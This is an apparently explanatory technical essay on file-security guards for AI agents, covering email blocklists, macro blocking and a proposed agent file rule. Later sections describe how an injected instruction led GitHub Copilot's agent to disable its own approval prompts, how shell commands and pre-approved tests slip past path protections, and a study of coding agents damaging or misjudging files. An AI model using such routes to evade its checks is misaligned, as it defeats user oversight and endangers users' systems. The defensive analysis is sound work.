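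Email services have worked on this problem for many years, mostly with blocklists, which refuse certain file types and accept all others. Attackers can read these lists, and since 2021 they have moved several times to file types the lists left out. A developer could start an agent's file check from one of these lists, but it would have the same gaps.

### Gmail's and Outlook's lists

Both lists consist of extensions, the part of a file's name after the last dot, such as `.exe` for a Windows program. Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* lists 54 extensions, which cover programs, scripts, installers, disk images (single files that hold the contents of a whole disk) and shortcuts (small files that open or run something else). Gmail also checks for these types inside compressed files and archives such as `.zip`. It blocks some password-protected archives and any document with malicious macros.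 Macros are program code stored inside an office document.

Outlook's list of blocked extensions is longer, at about 130, but Outlook checks attachments less thoroughly. Microsoft suggests that people who need to send a blocked file upload it to OneDrive and share a link, put it in a ZIP archive, or rename it with an accepted extension, and gives the example of a program renamed as a Word document. The advice is meant for colleagues with a legitimate reason to exchange programs, but the same methods work for anyone.

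It also creates a problem specific to agents. When an attachment is blocked, a person may give up or ask for help, but an agent told to get a file to the auditor by noon may find the help page and follow its instructions, much as the coding agents in PixelLeak worked around a missing upload function.

The lists overlap less than one might expect. The last column below comes from the list that Microsoft (2025) published for its chat service, Teams:

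| Extension | What it is | Gmail | Outlook | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.dll` | Program library | blocked | not listed | blocked |
| `.vhdx` | Virtual hard disk | not listed | blocked | not listed |
| `.docm` | Word document with macros | not listed | not listed | blocked |
| `.msix` | Windows installer | blocked | not listed | blocked |
| `.one` | OneNote notebook section | not listed | not listed | not listed |

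Some of these differences have good reasons. Gmail, for instance, can leave `.docm` off its list because it checks the macros themselves. Others seem to depend only on when somebody last revised the list.

In June 2025, Microsoft announced in *Update to Default blocked file types in Outlook web and new Outlook* (2025) that it would add `.library-ms` and `.search-ms` to the list of blocked types. A `.library-ms` file makes Windows show several folders as one, and a `.search-ms` file stores a search. Outlook on the web and the new Outlook for Windows began blocking both in July. Microsoft expected few organisations to notice, and administrators can exempt either type if they need it.

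Attackers had already used both library files and search files. Techzine's *Microsoft makes Outlook safer with more attachment blocking* reports that attackers could use library files to exploit a Windows flaw and steal NTLM hashes, which are scrambled forms of users' passwords. Attackers had abused the Windows feature behind search files since June 2022, three years before Outlook blocked the extension.

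The new entries would not have stopped the best-known library-file attack either. According to Mynavi News' *Outlook、添付禁止ファイルを追加* (2025), the attackers emailed a link to a ZIP file on Dropbox, so Outlook had no attachment to check. Microsoft recommends both cloud links and archives as workarounds for blocked attachments.

### Macros and the origin mark

In 2022, Microsoft changed Office to block macros based on where a document came from. Windows adds a label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet, including browser downloads and email attachments. Users who opened a marked document with macros used to see a warning with an "Enable content" button, but the new warning doesn't have that button.

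Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives the order in which Office now checks a marked document:

1. If the document is in a folder that the user or administrator has designated as a trusted location, the macros run.
2. If the macros carry a digital signature from a publisher that the computer trusts, they run.
3. If the organisation has a policy on macros, Office follows it.
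4. If the user enabled this document's macros before the change, they run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

A user can still override the block by opening the file's properties and ticking "Unblock", which removes the mark. This takes more deliberate effort than clicking the old button, which was in the warning itself.

The block applies only to Office on Windows. Microsoft began a preview on 12 April 2022. It briefly withdrew the change in early July after complaints from users, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite*. The general release began on 27 July, though organisations on the slowest update schedule waited until January 2023.

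### What attackers used instead

The email security company Proofpoint counted the attack campaigns that its analysts examined by hand. Computer Weekly gives its figures for the months before and after Microsoft's announcement about VBA, the main macro language in Office:

| Attachment | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with VBA macros | just under 70 campaigns | about 21 |
| Containers, such as archives and disk images | about 70 | nearly 200 |
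| Windows shortcuts | fewer than 10 | just over 70 |

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that macro use fell by about 66% overall. It also reports a 1,675% rise in campaigns with shortcuts, though an increase from only four campaigns to 71 would produce that percentage.

These figures end a month before the general release, so the block can't explain most of the fall. Sherrod DeGrippo, then Proofpoint's head of threat research, said attackers had started looking for alternatives as soon as Microsoft announced its plans. That is plausible, and Microsoft had also announced restrictions on XL4, an older kind of Excel macro, in October 2021. But the counts come from one company, and a single busy group of attackers can shift them. For example, XL4 macros spiked in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more email than usual.

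Later data make the case stronger. Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many with XL4, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that the total fell by nearly 66% in 2022 and that macros barely appeared in early 2023. (The percentage happens to match the earlier one, but it covers a different period.)

The attackers kept sending email, however. Disk images were popular until November 2022, when Microsoft fixed part of the weakness that made them useful. The use of shortcuts peaked in June and September 2022. Attackers then turned to OneNote files, and Proofpoint counted six campaigns using them in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. HTML and PDF attachments also increased. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* reports that one group that had relied almost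 entirely on macros tried as many as six different methods in a month.

The block appears to have worked very well against macros but much less well against malicious email in general. It probably also made attackers work harder, since they had to keep developing new methods. The files they switched to show six ways a file check can fail, each with a known fix.

### Types missing from the list

OneNote files were not on Gmail's or Outlook's list of blocked file types, and a OneNote page can contain other files, including programs. OneNote warned users who tried to open an embedded file, but they could click OK and continue.

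Microsoft fixed this in spring 2023 without blocking OneNote files. Microsoft's *OneNote blocks embedded files that have dangerous extensions* describes the change. OneNote no longer directly opens an embedded file if its extension is on Outlook's blocklist, but someone who trusts the file can save it and open the saved copy. Because OneNote now depends on Outlook's list, it may also fail to block a dangerous file type that is missing from that list.

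Outlook has tended to block file types after attackers have started using them. Outlook on the web started blocking the disk-image types `.iso` and `.img` at the end of May 2022, according to an update to Microsoft's *Changes to File Types Blocked in Outlook on the web* (2019). Their use in attacks had already risen sharply by then. TechRadar's *Microsoft blocks Outlook from sending two more file types over security concerns* reports that Microsoft scheduled a block on `.msix` and a related installer format for November 2026, although Gmail already blocked both and Teams already blocked `.msix`.

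An allowlist of file types doesn't need updating each time a new dangerous type is discovered. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, recommends in its *File Upload Cheat Sheet* allowing only the types that the business needs. Maria's firm might accept PDFs, current Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, plain text, common image formats and ZIP archives. The guard would have blocked `.one` and `.library-ms` before anyone knew they were dangerous.

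The allowlist also refuses legitimate files, such as an architect's drawing or a statistician's data file. A firm can estimate how often this would happen by running the allowlist for a month in a mode that only records what it would have refused. The firm can then add the file types that staff use regularly before it turns on blocking.

### Names that do not match the content

An allowlist of extensions still checks only file names. Teams has this limitation because, according to Microsoft, it identifies dangerous files by their extensions. In *Weaponizable file detection in Teams* (LF, 2026), a customer asked about renamed files, and a Microsoft support moderator replied that Teams doesn't inspect their content when it delivers a message. TechRadar's *Microsoft Teams is finally boosting security controls to let admins block custom* reported that Microsoft planned to let administrators choose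 their own blocked extensions from November 2026, but a longer list doesn't stop a dangerous file renamed with an extension that isn't on it.

The fix is to detect a file's type from its content and compare it with the name. Most formats have a recognisable structure. A PDF, for example, normally begins with `%PDF`. Traditional tools look for such signatures. This works well for PDFs and images but poorly for scripts and other text formats, which often have none.

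Google's open-source tool Magika instead identifies file types with a small neural network. Fratantonio and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, report an average F1 score of 99% on more than a million test files of over a hundred types. For PDFs, for example, the F1 score combines the share of files labeled as PDFs that really are PDFs with the share of real PDFs that the tool finds.

That score is very good, but the errors add up over thousands of files. If the tool mislabelled one file in a hundred and the assistant handled 3,000 files a month, the guard would wrongly stop about 30. The real number would depend on the firm's mix of files, and could be much lower if most were PDFs and spreadsheets. An average score also doesn't show how well the tool handles files designed to fool it. If the result is uncertain, the guard should treat the file as a mismatch.

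### Archives and disk images

A container file has a harmless type but can hold files of any other type. Outlook's list of blocked file types includes disk images but not `.zip`, so Outlook accepts a ZIP archive with a program inside. Gmail does better by looking inside archives, but a scanner can only inspect formats it can open. Wixey reports in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage* that Sophos, another security company, saw attackers use rare formats such as ARJ, LZH and XZ alongside ZIP and RAR.

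A guard should accept one or two common archive formats, unpack them and check every file inside. It should limit the number of nested layers and files, the unpacked size and the time spent, because a small archive can expand until it fills the disk. The guard should refuse any archive that exceeds a limit. If it accepted a partly checked archive, an attacker could get a dangerous file through by putting it last.

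The limits will catch some harmless archives, mainly large ones such as a year of scanned invoices or a photographer's originals, but the sender can usually split these. Office staff rarely need disk images, so an allowlist can leave them out with little disruption.

### Active content in permitted types

Active content is anything in a document that can run or fetch something when a person opens it. Macros are the best-known kind, but PDFs can also contain scripts, and Office documents can contain embedded files and links that load outside material. A file's name and detected type don't show whether it has active content, because the file really is a spreadsheet or a PDF.

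One repair is to remove the active content. Security products that do this take a document apart and build a new one from the text, tables and images. They don't have to recognise an attack to remove it, so they also work on new attacks. But they also damage legitimate files. A workbook that calculates prices with a macro loses the calculation, and rebuilding a digitally signed contract invalidates the signature. The guard should keep the original where only an administrator can retrieve it.

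Another fix is to accept only macros signed by a publisher that the organisation trusts. Maria's finance department could sign its forecasting workbook and keep using it. But the guard would block every unsigned macro, and these may be common in a small firm where staff write their own.

A signature shows who approved a macro, not whether it is safe. Microsoft warns that every macro validly signed with a trusted certificate will run, and that trusting a publisher affects all of Windows, not just Office. Microsoft also notes that, as an exception, a signature doesn't unblock an Excel add-in that has an origin mark.

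Some attacks, such as QR-code phishing, need no active content. In June 2026, PDFs carried 58% of the QR-code phishing attacks that Microsoft observed and Word documents carried 40%, according to its *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). A QR code is a picture of a web address, so it remains when a document is rebuilt. The guard would have to read the code and check the address as it would any other link.

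### Encrypted files

A scanner can't inspect a file it can't open. Proofpoint saw one group experiment with encrypted PDFs in April 2023, possibly to make them harder to identify and block. Gmail partly addresses this problem by refusing some password-protected archives.

Refusing all encrypted files would be safer, but this check probably has the highest share of false alarms, because banks, payroll companies and doctors encrypt sensitive files. If the sender is willing to use it, a link that requires sign-in protects the content just as well and lets the storage service scan it.

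Otherwise, a person can open the file in isolation, on a temporary virtual machine with no access to the company's network or accounts. The person enters the password there, and the system passes back only a flattened copy, such as a PDF made from pictures of the pages. Any malware in the original has no access to anything worth stealing and is deleted with the machine, unless it can break out. Isolation blocks fewer files than the other checks, because the user can still read the document. But it takes longer, and the copy loses anything a picture can't preserve, including a spreadsheet's formulas.

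Isolation would work for every incoming file, not just encrypted ones, but few people would accept it for a forty-page price list they need to edit. It makes most sense for files that the other checks can't identify as safe or unsafe.

### Lost origin marks

Office's macro block depends on the origin mark, which files easily lose. Windows can store the mark only on disks with the NTFS file system. Files inside a disk image or archive often arrived without the mark even when the container had it, which is why containers became popular with attackers in 2022. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, lists this among the ways of bypassing the mark and suggests blocking container files at the email gateway. Microsoft has closed some gaps one at a time, including one for OneNote attachments in early 2023, as the security company WithSecure told SecurityWeek.

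Cloud storage removes the mark in the course of normal use. According to Microsoft, a file that OneDrive's sync program downloads has no mark, and neither does one that a user opens from SharePoint with "Open in Desktop App". This creates a risk for Maria's firm:

1. A stranger emails Maria a workbook with a macro. If she opened the attachment herself, Office would block the macro.
2. Her assistant saves the workbook in the finance team's library, as she has asked it to do with all invoices.
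3. OneDrive copies it to Omar's computer without an origin mark.
4. Omar opens it, and under Office's usual settings he can enable the macro with one click.

The assistant has made a file from the internet look like a colleague's work, without anyone tampering with anything. Some organisations go further and add their SharePoint address to Windows' trusted sites so that finance staff can use macros. Microsoft warns that anyone who can add files to such a site can then add macros too, so an agent with that access could as well.

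To fix this, the guard should keep its own record of where each file came from, in a place that the storage service doesn't erase. The record should follow the file when the agent copies, converts or renames it. The guard can then still identify a stranger's workbook in the finance library and block its macros. Administrators can also configure Office to run only signed macros, regardless of a file's origin, so that a missing mark matters less.

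This will also block some safe files. If Maria has spent a week rewriting a supplier's template, the record still shows an outside origin. She should be able to clear the file after a scan, but the agent should not, because injected instructions could make it do so.

### A file-type rule for agents

An email filter checks a file once, when somebody sends it. An agent can upload a file today, rename it tomorrow and share it next week, and each action can make the file more dangerous. Microsoft's SharePoint server, for instance, gives agents tools for creating, renaming and sharing files. A guard for such an agent could apply these steps before each upload, rename and share:

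1. Take the name that the file will have after the action. If its extension is not on the allowlist, refuse.
2. Detect the type from the content. If it doesn't match the extension, or the detector is uncertain, refuse.
3. If the file is encrypted and the scanner can't open it, hold it for a person to open in isolation.
4. If the file is an archive, unpack it in isolation, up to two layers, 500 files and 200 megabytes. Apply steps 1 to 5 to each file inside. If any file fails or the archive exceeds a limit, refuse the whole archive.
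5. Look for active content. If it consists only of macros with a valid signature from a trusted publisher, continue. Otherwise, refuse the file and offer a copy without the active content.
6. Record the result, the file's origin and a fingerprint of its content, which is a short code that changes whenever the content does.
7. If the action is sharing, apply the reader-based rule to the recipients.

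The limits in step 4 are only a starting point. Documents created in Google Docs have no file extension, so the guard can use the type that Drive stores instead. Moving a file into a shared folder also counts as sharing here.

Renaming needs a check because Windows uses the extension to decide which program opens a file. The earlier rule for Microsoft's generic server allowed any request that changed only a file's name, and it would have to run this check first. The check adds little work because renaming doesn't change the content, so the guard can reuse the earlier scan if the fingerprint matches.

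By the time a file is shared, colleagues may have edited it for weeks, so its fingerprint often won't match. The guard then has to scan the current version and share only that version. If somebody changes the file after the scan but before it is shared, the guard starts again. The guard can't catch edits made after the auditor has access, so the storage service should also scan shared files whenever they change.

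The refused actions should be barred rather than approval-only. Maria knows whether the auditor should receive her budget, but she can't tell by looking at an archive whether it contains malware, so asking her would add a prompt but no information. An administrator can make exceptions by changing the allowlist or the trusted publishers.

The guard should also prevent the agent from getting around a refusal. If the guard stores a fingerprint of each refused file, it can recognise the same content under another name, or inside an archive after unpacking it. The agent's instructions should tell it to report a refusal to the user and stop, but the fingerprint check doesn't depend on the model following those instructions.

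The tool server or a gateway is a good place for these checks because both receive each file's name and content as arguments. With a browser agent, the application can check a local file before uploading it, but a new name typed into a web page is harder to intercept, so the storage service has to check the new name.

### Six files under the rule

Suppose Maria's firm allows the types listed earlier, and `.xlsm`, the format for Excel workbooks with macros. The table compares the rule with Outlook's blocklist, which would see only the final name of each file:

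| File | What it contains | What the assistant tries to do | Outlook's list | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `budget-2027.xlsx` | A workbook with no macros | Share it with the auditor, whose address Maria typed | accepts | Allowed |
| `invoice.pdf` | A Windows program | Save it in the finance library | accepts | Refused at step 2 |
| `statement.zip` | Files behind a password | Save it in the finance library | accepts | Held at step 3 |
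| `contracts.zip` | Two PDFs and a shortcut | Upload it | accepts | Refused at step 4, because shortcuts are not on the allowlist |
| `forecast.xlsm` | Macros that finance signed, and that Omar has since changed | Share it with a colleague | accepts | Refused at step 5; a copy without macros is available |
| `notes.txt` | A list of commands | Rename it `notes.bat` | blocks | Refused at step 1 |

The last two files passed the check when the assistant first uploaded them. The forecast's signature was valid then, but Omar's change invalidated it, and only the check at sharing detects this. The commands in `notes.txt` were ordinary text, but the new extension would have made Windows run them as a program.

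Some of the blocked files could well be harmless. The statement may be from Maria's bank, and Omar probably just corrected a formula. The shortcut among the contracts might be there because somebody archived a whole folder without looking. Each file takes a few minutes to resolve. Maria opens the statement in isolation, finance signs the forecast again, and the sender resends the contracts without the shortcut. With forty such files a day, the firm would have to widen its allowlist or hire somebody to clear the queue, and staff might start sending files from personal accounts.

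The rule accepts `notes.txt` under its original name because opening a text file normally doesn't run anything. That assumption fails for plain-text files that other programs read as instructions.

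## Text files written by coding agents that other programs run

Suppose Ines, a programmer at Maria's firm, asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent writes a one-line command that deletes old log files. The command doesn't run if the agent saves it in `notes.txt`, but if the agent saves it in `.bashrc`, a file in her home folder that the Bash shell runs when it starts, the command runs every time she opens a terminal.

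Both files are plain text with identical content, so a scanner that examines type and content can't tell them apart. With programs and macros, the danger is in the file itself. Here it depends on the file's path and on which program reads that path:

| File | Program that reads it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| `.bashrc` | Bash | A new terminal opens |
| `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Git | Someone saves a new version of the project |
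| `.vscode/settings.json` | VS Code, Microsoft's code editor | The project is open in the editor |
| `.mcp.json` | Claude Code | A session connects to the tool servers it lists |
| `Makefile` | The build program `make` | Someone builds the software |

An allowlist of file types wouldn't help Ines, because writing scripts and configuration files is most of a coding agent's job. Another program may also run the file days later, when the agent is no longer running, so no approval prompt appears. If the agent adds an editor settings file to a shared project, every colleague who downloads the project gets it.

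### The 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant, separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025, Johann Rehberger found that GitHub Copilot's agent could change a project's editor settings file, which included a setting that could turn off the approval prompts for the agent's own actions. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent turn off the prompts and then run commands on the developer's computer. Rehberger's account of the flaw, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, describes the result as a full compromise of the machine.

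The first step looked like ordinary work, since coding agents routinely edit project files and the altered file was still a valid settings file. Rehberger thinks reviewers may overlook the general pattern, which is that an agent that can write files may also be able to rewrite its own security settings.

Microsoft published the flaw on 12 August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists 17.14.12 as the first fixed version of Visual Studio 2022, Microsoft's larger development program, but doesn't name VS Code, where Rehberger demonstrated the attack. According to GCVE (2025), an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation.

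A month later, GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code would ask for confirmation before changing certain files, which users could specify with file patterns. This is a natural fix for this kind of flaw, though the flaw may not have prompted it.

A stronger fix is to ignore security settings that come from a place the agent can easily write to. Claude Code, for example, ignores any entry in a project's settings files that would turn on auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user, or bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. The user can enable bypass mode only when starting the program or in settings outside the project.

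### Which paths the agents protect

Claude Code has a built-in list of protected paths. In November 2026, the list in Anthropic's guide to permission modes covered Git's folder, the settings folders of several editors, shell start-up files, files that set up version-control hooks, the configuration of package managers and tool servers, and most of Claude Code's own configuration.

Codex protects fewer paths and enforces the protection differently, by running commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can reach. By default, commands can write only in the workspace, which is the current project folder and temporary folders. Within the workspace, `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` are read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. Ines's `.bashrc` is safe as long as she doesn't start Codex in her home folder.

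However, the `.vscode` folder isn't on OpenAI's list, so Codex can change the kind of file involved in the Copilot flaw without asking, although Codex keeps its own approval settings elsewhere. Users can add rules for other paths. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* blocks changes to `.devcontainer`, which holds settings for a development environment, and denies access to `.env` files, where programmers often keep passwords.

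In VS Code, Ines could use the setting that GitHub announced to add patterns such as these:

```json
"chat.tools.edits.autoApprove": {
  "**/.vscode/*.json": false,
  "**/.husky/**": false,
  "**/.env": false
}
```

The value `false` makes Copilot ask before it edits a matching file. The first pattern also covers the project's settings file. An agent that could edit that file without asking might be able to remove the other patterns. The second pattern covers a folder that many projects use for Git hooks.

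All these lists are blocklists, so they have the same weakness as Outlook's list of extensions. Somebody has to know that a path is dangerous before adding it. Claude Code's list doesn't include `Makefile` or `package.json`, which can both contain commands that developers run. Adding them would produce many prompts, because changing the build is a normal part of programming. It makes more sense to let the agent edit such files but to limit what the commands can do when they run.

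A path check also has to follow links, because a file with a harmless name can be a symbolic link, and writing to it changes another file. Claude Code checks where the link leads. Codex does something similar when `.git` is a small file that points to the real Git folder.

### Who approves the change

In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before writing to a protected path. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides whether to allow the write. A mode for unattended work denies the write, and bypass mode allows it. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so many users will never see a prompt about a changed start-up file.

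When Claude Code sends the request to the classifier itself, it leaves out the results of the agent's tool calls. This gives some protection from prompt injection, because hostile text in a web page or file doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may then have to judge `make build` without the contents of the `Makefile`, and the command would look routine even if an outsider had written that file.

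The classifier does receive the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude. That file isn't on the protected list either. A team could add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before editing it, even in auto mode.

Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, so a rule that denies edits to `.bashrc` doesn't depend on the model to comply, as an instruction to leave the file alone does.

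### Shell commands that write files

A coding agent can change a file with a built-in edit tool or with a shell command. The agent's application controls the edit tool and can check the path of each file. When the agent uses a shell command, another program writes the file, and the application may have only the text of the command to check.

According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, requiring approval for sensitive edits does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and automatic approval can bypass the requirement. GitHub warns that a shell command run by Copilot's command-line version can do anything the user's account can do. Copilot asks before it runs a command that could modify the system, but the user has to work out what the command will change.

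Pre-approved commands create a similar gap in Claude Code. Suppose Ines has allowed `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. Claude may edit the test files without asking, because they are ordinary project files, and the approved command then runs whatever they contain. A test could change a protected file without Claude calling the edit tool.

A sandbox closes this gap because the operating system applies the same limit to every program. If `.git` is read-only, it doesn't matter whether a text editor, a Python script or a test tries to change it. The three products use sandboxes quite differently:

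| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Optional | On by default | Optional |
| Network access in the sandbox | Off, except for approved hosts | Off | On |
| If a command needs more access | It can run again outside, unless strict mode is on | Codex asks the user | Depends on the permission settings |
| Main gap for the files discussed here | Unlisted files, and mistakes by the classifier | Editor settings and hook folders in the workspace | Commands that write files when the sandbox is off |

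Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code* describes the network setting for Copilot. With this setting on, a sandboxed command can't damage files elsewhere on the computer, but it may still be able to send out the files it can read. According to OpenAI, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer by default, so keeping the network off is an important part of its protection.

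### What 290 reports of file damage show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had weaknesses that could let them. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent without approvals.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. In 77 of them, a shell command got around a rule that applied only to built-in tools. In 52, a command filter failed because it checked a command's text instead of its effect. For example, blocking the delete command `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file.

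Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work such as builds and tests, and repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Others did not prevent damage to files inside the permitted area. Several reports describe agents changing an editor's security settings in products that allow all writes to the project.

Approval prompts often failed too. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. One Codex prompt showed a long script with error handling that only changed one word in a file.

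These counts can't show how often agents damage files, because people don't report the sessions where nothing goes wrong. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the paper has no figures for how much people used each one, so the counts can't be used to rank the products either. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

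### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, is a better place for the guard because every command has to go through it to change a file. They built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the real files, and first described it in April 2026.

YoloFS stages every change, which means that it keeps the change separate from the real files until the user accepts it. To do this, it maintains a map from each path to a staged copy, a real file or nothing:

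| What the agent does | What YoloFS records | The real files |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites `settings.json` | The path now leads to a staged copy | The old version remains |
| Deletes `README.md` | The path now leads to nothing | The file remains |
| Renames `old.csv` as `new.csv` | The new path leads to the real `old.csv`, and the old path to nothing | The file keeps its old name |

The agent's commands run as if all three changes had happened, but the agent can't commit its changes to the real files. At the end, the user reviews the differences and either commits or discards them.

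YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. If the list contains something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still review them.

A review at the end is too late for some actions. For these, YoloFS uses what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. When a program tries to open a file, YoloFS asks the user if no rule already decides whether to allow it. Each path has one of five settings: allow, ask, ask before writing, read-only or deny. A folder's setting applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it.

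The paper gives the example of an agent that builds a project containing a malicious component:

1. The agent runs the build command without a prompt.
2. The component's script tries to read the user's SSH key, a file used to sign in to other computers.
3. YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the path and the operation. The user refuses.
4. YoloFS stages any file changes the script makes, then gives the agent a list of them along with the refused request.
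5. The agent returns to the snapshot before the build and uses a different component.

The prompt in step 3 is about a private key, which most programmers would recognise as a strange thing for a build to need. An ordinary prompt would have been about the build command, which looks harmless. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the request.

Staging suits files that other programs run. Ines's terminal and editor use the real files, so a staged change to `.bashrc` or the editor's settings doesn't affect them until she commits it. This works only if all of the agent's writes go through YoloFS. The paper describes sending the agent's commands through it, and an editor's built-in edit tool would have to write through it too.

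### Tests of self-correction and user interaction

The researchers designed 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code checker, also did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. Some commands were readable scripts, while others hid their behaviour behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. A second test had 112 routine tasks, each with one file operation, such as copying or deleting a file.

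The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared it with Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Copilot's command-line version running Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini CLI running a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | Prompts per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the damage in 8; left it staged in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
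| Claude Code | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Failed 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Failed 9; couldn't run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex's result is hard to score. Codex asked to run each command outside the sandbox, but its prompt showed only the command and gave no sign of the hidden damage, so a user could easily have approved it.

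In one task, without special instruction to look for damage, Claude found that a formatting command had deleted two documents. It returned to the earlier snapshot and read the script to find out why. This suggests that agents often miss damage because they lack information about it.

The three tasks that Claude didn't correct are the most relevant here, because two involved configuration files. In one, an installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, and Claude judged the new content "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In the other, a repair tool changed two settings files and Claude accepted the changes as normal. An altered setting is harder to recognize as a mistake than a deleted document, because it can look like part of the job. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason not to rely on the agent to review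 changes to settings.

YoloFS reduced prompts mostly for work inside the project, where it showed none and Claude Code alone averaged 0.8 per task. For files outside the project, the difference was much smaller, with YoloFS averaging 0.9 and Claude Code 1.1. The researchers counted a prompt only when the agent needed an answer to continue, which appears to leave out the final review. The test program also approved every request it could, so the results don't show whether people would make better decisions with YoloFS's prompts.

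The researchers used a version of Claude Code from before auto mode became the default, so the current version would probably ask for permission less often than their baseline. YoloFS would still be better at detecting damage, because it records what a command did, whereas auto mode's classifier has to judge the command before it runs.

The projects in the first test had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, a single build can change thousands of files, and one bad change would be much harder to find in the list. The researchers also connected YoloFS to Copilot and Gemini but reported results only for Claude Code. YoloFS runs only on Linux and doesn't control effects outside the filesystem, such as network traffic.

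Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In a test on the Linux source code, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Whether undo can replace permission

If Ines can reverse everything an agent does, asking her first mostly wastes her time. This argument is strong for local edits. Overwritten files made up 44% of the actual and demonstrated harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports, and deleted files another 39%. Staging could in principle have reversed nearly all of it. Without staging, the harm was wholly or partly permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

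Existing undo features cover less than they seem to. The Keep and Undo buttons in VS Code apply only to changes made by supported edit tools, not to files changed by a script, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. OpenAI advises Codex users to save versions in Git frequently. This works well for source code, but Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the programmer has set it to ignore, which often include those containing passwords. An agent that can write to the `.git` folder can damage the version history, which is a good reason for Codex to make the folder read-only.

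Undo also has to happen before another program acts on the file. If Ines restores `.bashrc` after opening a terminal, the command has already run. Staging prevents this for programs outside the session. Commands inside the session use the staged files, so a staged Git hook could run as soon as the agent saves a version of the project. YoloFS would stage the hook's changes to files but wouldn't stop it from sending data over the network.

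The final review could also cause approval fatigue if Ines has to check two hundred changed files. A review window should list changes to start-up files, hooks and settings first, and require her to accept each one separately. There are usually few of them, and she can judge them better than the agent did in the two failed tasks.

Leaks made up the remaining 17% of the harm, and undo can't reverse them. A snapshot can restore a deleted key but can't remove a stolen copy from an attacker's computer. Zhong and colleagues therefore still require permission to read secrets, even though they designed YoloFS to reduce prompts.

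Files that the agent needs for its work have to stay readable, so its network access has to be restricted separately. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This is sensible, but an agent can still send data out through a permitted domain. The example profile in OpenAI's guide allows all of GitHub's subdomains, including the one that programs use to create repositories. An agent with that profile and a developer's own sign-in could publish private files, as agents did with screenshots, and returning to a snapshot wouldn't remove the published files.
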